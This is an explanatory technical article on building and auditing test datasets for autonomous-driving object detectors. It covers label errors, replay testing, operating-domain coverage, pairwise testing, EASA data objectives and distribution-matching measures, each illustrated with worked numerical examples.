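Testers need recordings of real drives, and a reference label for every object in them, to count how many signs or pedestrians a detector finds in time. Developers produce both in a repeating process that *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls a data flywheel. Software picks out frames that a model in service got wrong, annotators relabel them, engineers retrain the model, and the new version goes back into the cars. Test data can come from the same process, and an error at any step can change a detector's score even when the detector hasn't changed.

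### From the car to a labeled frame

Suppose a test car drives through a town for 40 minutes at dusk. Near the end, a woman steps out from behind a parked van, and the driver brakes hard.

The sensors produce more data than the car can upload, so the car holds the last 30 seconds in memory and saves them only when a trigger fires, such as hard braking. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a "Critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. A trigger that depends on the detector distorts the test. For example, a rule that saves a clip whenever a pedestrian is within 10 meters saves nothing if the detector misses the pedestrian. Clips of hard braking are mostly difficult cases, so developers also need clips saved at random times to estimate a failure rate.

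Next, software aligns the sensors' data in time and position. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds per turn, and in that time a car at 30 m/s moves 3 meters. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) examined ten sequences from each of three datasets and found boxes that fitted the lidar points but not the vehicle's position at the time given for the frame. Their program shifted each vehicle's points to a common time, then searched for a series of boxes that fitted the points and followed a physically possible path. The original boxes were up to 2.5 meters from the corrected ones, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error tended to grow with speed. If a vehicle's box is off by 2.5 meters and the test allows an error of 2 meters, a detector that locates the vehicle perfectly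 will fail.

The researchers then shifted the reference boxes in the Argoverse 2 dataset by random errors of about the size they had measured. The average precision of a detector called VoxelNeXt fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop of 4.5 points, which is larger than its 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector. The effect on the whole dataset is probably smaller, because the researchers measured the errors in its ten fastest sequences. The corrected boxes are also estimates, since no independent instrument recorded where the vehicles were.

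At 10 frames a second, a 40-minute drive gives 24,000 frames per camera, and annotators label only some of them. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the same Swedish group interviews as Habibullah and colleagues, quotes an engineer whose team uses the model's own uncertainty to choose more data. This is a sensible way to find training examples, but it can leave the worst errors out of a test set, because a detector that misses a person completely may report no uncertainty, so nobody selects the frame. Testers can avoid this by drawing frames at random within each operating condition.

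Annotators then draw a box around each object, choose its class and give it the same identifier in successive frames. The instructions they follow can also distort the result. If the instructions don't say whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian, two annotators may label similar riders differently, and a detector that gives both riders the same class will be marked wrong on one of them.

### What a replay can test

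Once the drive has labels, engineers can run every later release of the perception software on it, because the light that reached the camera that evening does not depend on what the software computes from it. The sensors and their settings must stay the same, however. Engineers need new recordings if they mount the camera 20 centimeters higher or if new software changes the exposure time.

The replay must also match conditions in the car. A laboratory server may process every frame while the car's computer skips some under heavy load, so the replay would find objects that the car would miss. Stored video may also be more compressed than the images the car processes. A simple check is to replay the software release the car was running that evening and compare its output with the boxes the car recorded.

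A replay cannot show what would have happened if the car had driven differently. Suppose the new release detects the woman one second before the driver braked, early enough for the planner to brake at 5 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car would have slowed to 32 km/h in that second and would be 2.5 meters behind its recorded position. From then on, the recording shows the street from the wrong position. The woman, who jumped back in the recording, might have walked on when she saw the car slow down, and the driver behind might have braked late. The replay can therefore test whether the detector finds her in the recorded frames, but not whether the car would have avoided a collision. Engineers can re-create the drive in a simulator with road users who react, but they then have to show that the reactions are realistic.

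### From boxes to a verdict

Changing the distance limit for matching a detected box to a reference object can reverse a comparison between two releases. Suppose release 7 places 900 of 1,000 pedestrians within 1 meter of their reference positions and 940 within 2 meters, while release 8 places 920 within 2 meters. If testers score release 7 with a 1-meter limit and release 8 with a 2-meter limit, recall seems to rise from 0.90 to 0.92, but it falls from 0.94 to 0.92 if they use the 2-meter limit for both. Changing the areas in which scoring software ignores all boxes can have a similar effect. The KITTI dataset has "don't care" regions for objects that nobody labeled, and enlarging such a region removes any misses inside it from the count.

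The testers then calculate the score for each slice, such as pedestrians in rain. This requires a record of the weather in every clip, which datasets rarely contain. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) suggest adding the weather afterward from the weather service Open-Meteo, and road features from the public map OpenStreetMap. They warn that the weather data comes from models and may not match conditions at the car, and that the map may be out of date. Suppose a detector finds 80% of 1,000 pedestrians in rain and 95% of 9,000 in dry weather. If the weather service wrongly reports rain for a tenth of the dry-weather pedestrians, the "rain" slice contains 1,900 pedestrians, and the detector's recall in rain appears to be 87% instead of 80%. Slices also cover only the conditions that someone thought to record, so researchers have developed automated searches for conditions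 where a detector performs poorly.

Comparing two releases is most informative when both run on the same frames. If release 7 finds 970 of 1,000 pedestrians and release 8 finds 975, the new release may have gained 15 and lost 10. Those 10 deserve a close look, because a car that used to detect them would now miss them. The comparison fails if the test set changes between tests, for example if someone adds 200 difficult night scenes before testing release 8.

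Finally, engineers use the failures to guide data collection, looking for similar scenes to train on. The failed verification frames must stay out of the training data, and so must neighboring frames from the same clip, which are nearly identical. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 that found some of the same streets in the training and test parts. When the researchers separated the parts geographically, the scores of software that draws road maps from sensor data dropped significantly. Another method detects near-copies by comparing short image fingerprints, which are similar for similar images. Once engineers have used a failed verification frame for development, testers should remove it from the verification data and replace it with a new recording.

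### Where reference labels come from

Human annotators can use context and replay a clip until they understand it. But they usually work from the same sensor data as the detector, so if darkness hides a pedestrian in the recording, the label will probably be missing too. Human labeling is also expensive. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) puts human labeling of the training images of four datasets at 6,703 hours and about $124,000, compared with 1.3 hours and $1.18 for labeling by existing large models.

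An automatic labeler that runs offline can be far larger than the detector in the car, and it can use future frames as well as past ones. Once the woman has stepped out from behind the van, it can track her back through earlier frames and add boxes to those in which only her foot was visible. But it also makes mistakes, and it may make the same ones as the detector if both learned from similar data.

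*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) measures mistakes in automatic labels for lidar recordings made from a bicycle. On a test set of 86 frames labeled by hand, the automatic labels had an mAP of 63.9, with an average precision of only 51.7 for pedestrians. The researchers trained four detectors further on automatic labels, and all four matched the human labels better than the automatic labels did. Testing against the automatic labels would have counted some of the detectors' correct answers as errors. The researchers avoided this by testing against the human labels.

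A detector's good performance doesn't show that the automatic labels it was trained on are accurate. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, the labeling settings with the highest precision against human labels produced the worst detectors.

Many teams combine the two methods by having people correct labels drawn by a model. For *DriveOSS* (2026), a lidar dataset that includes unexpected objects, annotators corrected a network's labels and marked the unexpected objects by hand, because the network could label only a fixed list of classes. Labels made this way might favor a detector similar to the network that drew them. Here, the detector with the same architecture as the network scored 35.0% on the known classes, while two other detectors scored 58.4% and 54.1%. Any such advantage was too small to put it ahead, but could still have raised its score.

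Better sensors provide a more independent reference. A satellite receiver with a correction signal can locate a vehicle to within a few centimeters, but the vehicle has to carry one, and tall buildings or tunnels disturb the signal. A pedestrian can wear the equipment in a backpack, but this changes how the pedestrian looks to the detector. A drone can see people hidden behind parked vans, but not people under trees. The drone's clock must also match the test car's, because an error of a tenth of a second shifts the measured position of a car moving at 50 km/h by 1.4 meters.

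The cheapest method compares the car's own sensors with each other, without a separate reference. Suppose the camera and the lidar each find 810 pedestrians, and 729 of these are the same people. The camera found 729 of the lidar's 810, so its recall seems to be 0.90. This estimate is right only if the two sensors miss people independently. If there were 1,000 pedestrians and thick fog hid 100 of them from both sensors, the camera's true recall was 810 out of 1,000, or 0.81. Comparing sensors can therefore expose faults in a single sensor across a whole fleet, but it misses faults that the sensors share.

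### How often are the labels wrong?

Two studies have measured errors in well-known driving datasets by relabeling their images. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabeled KITTI, the validation part of Cityscapes and two collections of everyday photographs, and added missing objects to the Cityscapes training part. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, then others drew boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each box. Their answers give each box a "soft label", a probability for each class. The table gives the number of errors per 100 original labels, first for all objects with a soft label of at least 0.5, then for clear cases only (at least 40 pixels tall and a soft label of at least 0.8).

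| Dataset and objects counted | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all | 57.4 | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| KITTI, clear cases | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Cityscapes, all | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes, clear cases | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

KITTI's figure is high partly because the researchers counted objects in the "don't care" regions as missing, although the original annotators had left them out on purpose. Most of the other missing objects were small. Even counting only the clear cases, both datasets are missing more than two objects per 100 labels.

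The new labels are incomplete too. When experts searched 600 random KITTI images, they found that the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. In Cityscapes, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%.

The new labels greatly changed the detectors' scores. On KITTI, the mAP of RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first of six detectors. The researchers conclude that rankings remain largely stable, which is roughly true for the everyday photographs but not for KITTI. They suggest that the trained detectors had become biased toward the original data. A detector that learns to leave out the same objects as the annotators gets an inflated score on the original labels.

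In an earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabeled 1,497 KITTI images that had 896 pedestrian labels. They asked 11 people whether each object was a real human and another 11 what the person was doing. They then scored each object by multiplying the share who answered "human" by the share who answered standing, walking or running. Outside the "don't care" regions, and counting only people at least 25 pixels tall, the original labels missed 228 pedestrians with a score of at least 0.5 and 97 with a score of at least 0.8. More than half of the 228 therefore scored below 0.8, which means the annotators noticeably disagreed about them. For these pedestrians, the choice of threshold determines whether a detector's box counts as correct.

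The researchers report that 18% to 49% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, depending on the definition. Their formula counts a badly placed label twice in the total, once as an original label and once as a missed person, so the percentages are approximate.

Software can search for such errors by looking for confident detections without a label, but it misses many of them. In the same study, the detector YOLOX found at most 186 of 330 label errors and Cascade R-CNN at most 260, and under looser definitions the search missed up to 66%. Quick corrections can even make the labels worse. When Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people the single question "Is it a pedestrian?", the answers introduced several hundred new errors, more than they removed. The single question took 38 seconds of work per box, compared with 125 seconds for the full procedure.

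### Why annotators get it wrong

The same Swedish interviews suggest that small errors in the position of a box matter less than inconsistent classes. An engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the same type of object would get different classes from one image to the next, because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently". When workshop participants voted on which annotation problems mattered most, consistency got the most votes of any quality problem (16% of 31 votes), and pixel precision got none. The interviewees also said that annotation costs rise in proportion to the amount of data but exponentially with quality, so teams with a fixed budget have to trade one for the other.

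More recently, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes in Europe between October 2024 and April 2025. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* identifies 18 types of annotation error from these interviews. One project used a class list from the United States that did not include trams. Annotators in another could not tell which pedestrians counted as "relevant". One expert complained of instructions 140 pages long, and another said that annotators trusted automatic labels too much and simply approved them. Several experts described processes without feedback, in which the same mistakes returned in every batch. In a related study, *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda (2025) traces how flaws in annotation requirements carry over into the data and the finished system.

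The interviews don't show how common each error is, and the researchers dropped types that came up three times or fewer, which may include rare but dangerous ones. In a 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues measured the tendency to approve a suggested label by showing annotators the same objects with and without a proposed class. The proposal raised the average probability of that class by 6.1 percentage points on Cityscapes, but on KITTI the probability was 1.8 points lower with the proposal. The risk depends on the data, so a team using automatic labels would have to measure it on its own images.

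Systematic annotation errors are more dangerous than random ones. If annotators miss pedestrians at random, a detector can still learn to find them, and its correct detections of the unlabeled pedestrians will be counted as false. If annotators always miss people sitting at bus stops, the detector may learn to miss them too, and its score will stay high.

### When 1% of the labels are wrong

Suppose a test set shows 100,000 real pedestrians. Annotators labeled 99,000 of them, missed the other 1,000, and mistakenly labeled 1,000 mailboxes and posters as pedestrians. The set has 100,000 labels, of which 1% are wrong. The detector matches 99,900 of these labels, so its measured recall is 99.9%.

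The detector failed to match only 100 labels, so it must have reported a pedestrian for at least 900 of the 1,000 mailboxes and posters. That already suggests that it learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Nobody knows yet how many of the unlabeled pedestrians it found. The true recall can lie anywhere between these limits:

| | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled pedestrians found | 98,900 | 99,000 |
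| Unlabeled pedestrians found | 0 | 1,000 |
| True recall | 98.9% | 100% |

The detector may have missed anywhere from zero to 1,100 people, and the upper figure is eleven times the number in the test results. The worst case is plausible because the people annotators overlook are often small or partly hidden, which also makes them hard for a detector to find.

An audit can narrow this range. First, experts check all 100 labels that the detector failed to match. Suppose 60 mark real pedestrians and 40 mark mailboxes. If the testers stop here and delete the 40 wrong labels, measured recall rises to 99.94%. This correction makes the result less accurate, because it removes labeling errors that count against the detector and leaves those in its favor.

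The experts must therefore also search a random sample of images for pedestrians without a label. Suppose they search 5% of the images and find 50 such pedestrians, of whom the detector missed 30. Scaling up to the whole set gives an estimated 30 / 0.05 = 600 missed pedestrians without a label. Adding the 60 from the first check gives an estimated 660 missed pedestrians in 100,000, or a recall of 99.34%.

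Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. If the 30 misses are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the number expected in such a sample is about 20 to 43. The total number of missed people is then between about 460 and 920, and recall is between 99.1% and 99.5%, well below the original figure of 99.9%.

However, the misses may not be independent. If the 30 misses come from three people, each missed in ten successive frames, the experts have observed only three failures, and the interval is much wider. Sampling whole encounters instead of single frames avoids counting the same failure repeatedly. The experts can also make mistakes, and adding more experts would not help with a person nobody can see in the image. Finding those people requires another sensor, such as a drone or a thermal camera. Experts may also disagree about whether a shape is a pedestrian, so testers should report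 the result under both a strict and a loose definition.

### Tracing a result back to an image

Correcting labels changes scores even if the detector stays the same. RT-DETR-L, for example, lost 51 points on KITTI without any change to its weights. Testers therefore have to record the scoring rules and the exact version of the images and labels with each score. If the labels change between two releases of a detector, testers can still compare the releases fairly by scoring both on the old labels and again on the new ones.

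Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, organize this record-keeping around the dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800. It has six stages. Engineers write safety requirements for the dataset, design it, and then implement it by collecting and labeling the data. Next they verify that the dataset meets its requirements and validate that it suits its intended use. In the last stage, maintenance, they update it as roads and conditions change. Each dataset requirement must be traceable back to a requirement for the AI system and forward to a test case. For the woman in the example drive, the full chain might look like this:

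| Link | Record |
|---|---|
| Requirement for the detector | Find pedestrians within 50 meters at dusk in time to stop |
| Requirement for the dataset | At least 2,000 different pedestrians at dusk, from towns that do not appear in the training data |
| Check of the dataset | Count the pedestrians and compare the lists of towns |
| Recording | Drive, clip and frame numbers, trigger, sensor calibration |
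| Label | Version of the instructions, annotator, reviewer, date of each correction |
| Test result | Release 8, version of the scoring software, matching limit of 1 meter, pedestrian missed |

If someone later discovers that the camera was miscalibrated that week, the engineers can find every affected image and repeat only the tests that used those images. They can also explain to a reviewer why a particular pedestrian is not counted.

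The checks are only as good as the requirements behind them. One example from Abbaspour and colleagues requires at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated, so a set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations. This catches images that dropped out of the labeling process, but it counts images rather than objects, so a dataset could pass even if annotators had missed a tenth of the objects, as in Cityscapes. Another requirement allows at most 70% of a labeled pedestrian to be hidden. The example accepts 70.0% and rejects 70.1%, a difference that no annotator could judge reliably. A useful dataset requirement would also set a maximum rate of missing labels and specify the random audit that checks it.

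Companies often lack the records for such a chain. Saeeda and colleagues report that documentation gets lost when work passes between car makers, suppliers and annotation firms. One expert said that teams labeling data in-house may explain details only in meetings, where they are "easily forgotten". An interviewee in the older Swedish study expected customers to ask for all documentation and traceability when assembling their safety case. If nobody recorded which instructions the annotators followed, an auditor who finds a wrong label cannot tell whether the error is isolated or affects every similar object in the dataset.

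## How can a dataset be shown to cover the operating conditions?

A test set can have perfect labels and still contain no stop signs in heavy rain. A good score on it is then no evidence about heavy rain. To rule out such gaps, engineers try to show that the data cover the whole ODD. Their argument rests on four premises:

- They have described the ODD by the right dimensions, such as rain, fog and light.
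- They have divided each dimension finely enough, for example into four levels of rain.
- The data fill the divisions, including the combinations of levels that can occur together.
- The detector performs about equally well throughout each division, so results on the tested images carry over to the rest.

If all four hold and the detector does well in every division, it should do well throughout the ODD. Counting images tests only whether the divisions are full, so it cannot reveal a dimension that nobody listed. Choosing the dimensions takes knowledge of the roads and the vehicle. Kroth and colleagues, for example, note that low bridges and overhanging vegetation matter to trucks but are largely absent from current perception datasets.

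### Six conditions and 1,728 combinations

In the stop-sign example, Hawkins lists six conditions under which the detector must keep its required mAP of 0.90. The list is deliberately simplified.

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Hidden part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
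| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Hawkins also sets five requirements for the data. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's camera and show only signs found on UK roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Every kind of sign must have the same number of samples. The data must also include samples of "each viable combination" of the six conditions.

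The roughly 52,000 images in the example come from German roads and show 43 classes of sign. The engineers removed signs that the UK does not use, merged some rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs. They found too few images with heavy rain, so they added generated ones.

The requirement for combinations is demanding. Six conditions with these levels have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, while 52,000 images over 43 classes average about 1,200 per class. Even if every stop-sign image showed a different combination, about 500 combinations would be missing. Not all combinations are viable, however. If glare cannot occur in the dark or in dense fog, 1,080 remain, or about one stop-sign image for each. But the engineers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing, or about 240 stop-sign images. Hawkins doesn't list the viable combinations or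 count the images in each, so the example doesn't show how close the data came to meeting the requirement.

### How fine should the divisions be?

Dividing fog into coarse levels can hide conditions in which a detector performs poorly. Hawkins's engineers added artificial haze to test images, and the chosen detector kept an mAP of at least 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Suppose "medium fog" covered settings from 0.4 to 0.6. A tester with images only at 0.45 would conclude that the detector works in medium fog, although its mAP falls below 0.90 at settings above 0.5.

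Finer divisions would help, but splitting every level of all six conditions in two raises the number of combinations from 1,728 to 110,592. It is more practical to split a level only where performance changes within it. For example, if a detector finds 92% of the signs in medium fog overall, but 98% in the thinner half and 86% in the thicker half, the testers should treat the halves as separate levels.

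This check works only for differences that testers can measure. Two signs can both be 50% hidden even though a branch covers the lower edge of one and all the letters on the other. Backgrounds, distances and camera angles also vary within a single combination. The premise of steady performance is therefore much harder to support for a system that receives camera images than for one that receives only a few numbers.

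### Testing pairs instead of every combination

Software testers have long had the same problem of too many combinations to test. One of their solutions is pairwise testing, which requires every pair of levels from two different conditions to appear together in at least one test case. "Dense fog with a severely damaged sign" is one such pair. The stop-sign example has 183 pairs, and each test case covers 15 of them because it sets a level for all six conditions. Covering every pair takes at least 16 cases, since rain and fog alone have 16 combinations. A standard mathematical construction does it in 25.

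Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch applied the method to images in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They described a child crossing the road at an intersection by ten dimensions, including time of day, road surface and contrast with the background, which gave 11,520 combinations. They excluded 2,304 of these with a rule that wet or icy roads always produce reflections. A program then covered every remaining pair of values with 21 test cases and every remaining group of three with 73.

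Random selection was less efficient. Sets of 21 randomly chosen cases typically missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs, and sets of 50 missed about three. Driving without targeting particular conditions would probably miss more pairs, because some conditions are much rarer on the road than others.

The method also shows how many extra test cases are needed when a dimension is added later. The researchers had 420 test cases, all with normal road friction, for a road model with 15 dimensions. When they added three more levels of friction, 63 more cases were enough to cover the new pairs.

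Next, they measured existing datasets. Cityscapes has no detailed record of operating conditions, so they used the presence or absence of 34 labeled classes, such as "tunnel" or "truck", as dimensions. The 2,307 training images they analyzed covered 89.8% of the 2,244 possible pairs of values, and 464 validation images covered 82.9%, although 13 suitable test cases would cover them all. A larger set of 10,557 images from a dataset linked to Audi reached 96.4% on a similar list. Some of the missing pairs in Cityscapes are meaningless. For example, one class marks the recording car, which appears in every training image, so pairs that require its absence never occur there. Other gaps matter more, such as the absence of tunnels from the validation images, but the coverage percentage counts both kinds equally.

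Pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three conditions. Hawkins's verification set includes fog, a partly hidden sign and low light together, because experts expected that combination to be particularly difficult. These three conditions can vary in 36 combinations, so 25 test cases must leave out at least 11. Pairwise coverage also requires only one image of each pair, but estimating how often the detector would succeed in those conditions takes many more.

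The case for pairwise testing comes from conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies of spacecraft and medical programs in which many errors depended on only one or two inputs. They did not test whether this also holds for detectors, because their experiments measured dataset coverage, not network failures. Pairwise testing is still a sensible minimum, since it quickly reveals combinations missing from the dataset.

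### What the European aviation regulator expects

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning in aviation. It contains several objectives for data:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| DM-01 | Collect data in accordance with the ODD and the data quality requirements |
| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets, with particular attention to the independence of the test set |
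| DM-07 | Check the data throughout the process, including their completeness and representativeness |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate and that the test data cover the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete, including its performance over all pairs of ODD parameters |

EASA does not define what covering a pair of parameters means. The stop-sign example has 15 pairs of conditions, such as rain and fog, but 183 pairs of levels. A developer could test a few rainy and foggy images and argue that the pair "rain and fog" is covered. EASA has since released a proposed third issue of the paper for comment, so the wording may change.

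To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, with one dimension per parameter, and counting the data points in each box. It says this assessment must be made case by case and usually needs extensive expert judgment. Representativeness means that the samples are independent and follow the right distribution. Developers can use statistical tests to check this for simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, but EASA warns that such tests may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can codify every possible background.

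One alternative in the paper is a function that takes a whole dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The probability should be high for suitable datasets and low for unsuitable ones. Developers can check this without labels, but they need examples of both kinds of dataset. An unsuitable dataset unlike any of those examples may still get a high probability.

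### Removing combinations that cannot matter

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) turn EASA's idea of counting boxes into a full procedure in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). They first remove combinations of operating conditions that are impossible or harmless, then require at least one example of each remaining combination. They tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

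VerticalCAS receives five values instead of camera images: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time to their closest approach and the previous advice. These inputs are also the dimensions of its ODD. The stop-sign detector receives an image with millions of pixel values, and an ODD condition such as "high rain" is only a brief description of that image.

The researchers divided the altitude difference into 100 steps of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and each of the other values into 9 to 60 steps. This gave 55,296,000 combinations. Leaving out the previous advice as a variable and fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed reduced the number to 192,000.

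Next, they used physics. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute changes altitude by at most 53 feet per second. A near collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. If the closest approach is τ seconds away, a near collision is possible only from an altitude difference of up to

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

At ten seconds, that is 633 feet, so the researchers dropped all larger differences. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations. The available simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The procedure's main product is a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can use to create new scenarios.

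Two of the reductions are open to question. The researchers could fix the other aircraft's vertical speed because it always flew level in the simulations. But the stated ODD allows it to climb or descend, so covering all 76,416 combinations would still leave out most of that ODD. The researchers also call diverging encounters non-critical, although an aircraft can reverse its vertical movement within seconds. A faulty network might even command such a reversal and cause a conflict.

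A combination counts as covered even if the network gives the wrong advice for it. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe coverage as "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

Gaps in a dataset's coverage are easier to fill in a simulator than on the road. Kroth and colleagues suggest comparing the intended ODD with the recorded one and planning further drives to cover the difference. A team can find cobbled streets and tram crossings on a map and wait for roughly the right weather, but it cannot schedule an encounter with a particular kind of road user. There is also no comparable database for finding temporary changes to the road.

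### Extra rare cases and how to weight them

A complete test set needs extra rare cases and a representative one needs everyday proportions, but one set can be both if testers know how common each condition is. If 2% of stop signs on the road appear in heavy rain, a representative set of 4,000 signs contains 80 in heavy rain. To learn more about heavy rain, testers might use 1,000 signs at each of the four rain levels. Hawkins follows the same logic by adding extreme conditions to the verification data and balancing its classes less strictly than those in the development data.

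Suppose the results are as follows:

| Rain | Share of signs on the road | Signs in the test set | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1,000 | 1% |
| Low | 20% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Medium | 8% | 1,000 | 5% |
| High | 2% | 1,000 | 20% |

The detector misses 280 of the 4,000 signs, or 7%. To estimate the rate on the road, testers weight each level's miss rate mₖ by its share wₖ on the road:

m = Σ wₖmₖ = 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.9%

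The estimate depends on the share of signs at each level. If heavy rain accounts for 4% of signs and dry weather for 68%, it rises to 2.3%. The signs sampled within each level must also be typical of that level. A thousand signs recorded in one thunderstorm would mostly reflect the conditions in that storm rather than heavy rain in general.

Testers cannot reweight hand-picked cases in this way without knowing how common those cases are, so they should report results separately for the signs that Hawkins's experts chose as especially difficult.

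### Comparing data with a target distribution

Reweighting and representativeness both require a target distribution, which describes how often each condition should occur. A companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), ranks the possible sources for this distribution. Engineers should use data from real operation if they have them, and otherwise data from representative simulations. If they have neither, they can rely on a physically motivated assumption, and after that on expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. They record the source of the target in every case.

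The obvious next step is a chi-squared test. Engineers divide the parameter's range into bins and compare the number of samples Oᵢ in each with the number expected from its target share pᵢ and the total n:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ)

The data fail the test if χ² is too large to be a plausible result of chance. But for a given difference in shares, χ² grows in proportion to the number of samples. Suppose two bins should each hold half the data, and they hold 50.1% and 49.9%. The limit at the usual 5% level is 3.8. With 10,000 samples χ² is 0.04 and the data pass, but with 1.97 million it is 7.9 and they fail. Stefani and colleagues found that the test rejected even a parameter whose distribution was almost exactly as intended, however many bins they used.

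They therefore turned to two measures of how large the difference is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares target shares Pᵢ with observed shares Qᵢ, and Cramér's V removes the sample size from χ²:

D = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)  V = √(χ² / n)

Both are zero when the data match the target exactly. The researchers propose these ratings, which they describe as engineering guidance and not regulatory limits:

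| Rating | D | V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter passes only if every bin contains at least one sample and both measures are within an agreed limit, such as "good" or better. The rule about bins matters because D is infinite if a bin that should contain samples is empty. The researchers avoid this by giving each empty bin a share of one in a million, but the share they choose affects the rating. With 100 equal bins, one empty bin adds about 0.09 to D, but it would add 0.16 if the substitute share were one in a billion.

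They applied the measures to simulated data from VerticalCAS and from a horizontal counterpart, which advises pilots to turn:

| Parameter | Bins filled | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: altitude difference | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Horizontal: distance | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
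| Horizontal: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight parameters pass. The data fill nearly 90% of the bins for altitude difference, but that parameter fails because most samples lie within 500 feet, while the target spreads them over 2,800 feet in each direction. The target itself may be partly wrong, since the researchers based their targets on expert assumptions and acknowledge that realistic encounters mostly involve small altitude differences.

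The reported values of V do not fit the published formula. When data are close to the target, D is roughly V²/2, so a V of 0.0060 should go with a D of about 0.00002. The reported D is 0.0019, about a hundred times larger. The numbers agree if the researchers also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, and in their discussion they mention dividing by the "degrees of freedom", which is that number. By the published formula, V for the altitude difference would be about 1.7, a clear failure, instead of 0.17, which the researchers rate "good".

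### A good rating with almost no heavy rain

The limits themselves can also let a serious gap through. Suppose the target shares for rain are the 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% used above, and the dataset contains 80%, 17%, 2.8% and 0.2%. Heavy rain is ten times too rare, so a set of 10,000 images has 20 of them instead of 200. The divergence is

D = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.17) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.028) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.002) ≈ 0.07

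This counts as "good". The published formula gives a V of 0.26, which is "moderate", so the dataset fails. If engineers also divide by one less than the number of bins, V is 0.15, and the dataset passes on both measures.

D is low because it weights each level by its target share, which is only 2% for heavy rain. But heavy rain accounted for 21% of the missed signs in the earlier example. Stefani and colleagues suggest stricter limits for parameters that matter more for safety, and a minimum number of samples per bin. The minimum would be more useful here, because a dataset could meet a stricter limit on rain as a whole and still have too few samples at one level.

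The measures also treat one parameter at a time. A dataset could have the right shares of rain and darkness without a single image of rain in the dark. The measures also don't account for the many rows that come from successive moments of the same simulated encounter.

### Coverage as a shape

Some researchers avoid bins and treat the data as points in a space with one axis per parameter. The simplest measure is the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. The hull can contain large empty areas. If a dataset contains dry days, dry nights and days with heavy rain, the hull also includes moderate rain at dusk, which nobody recorded.

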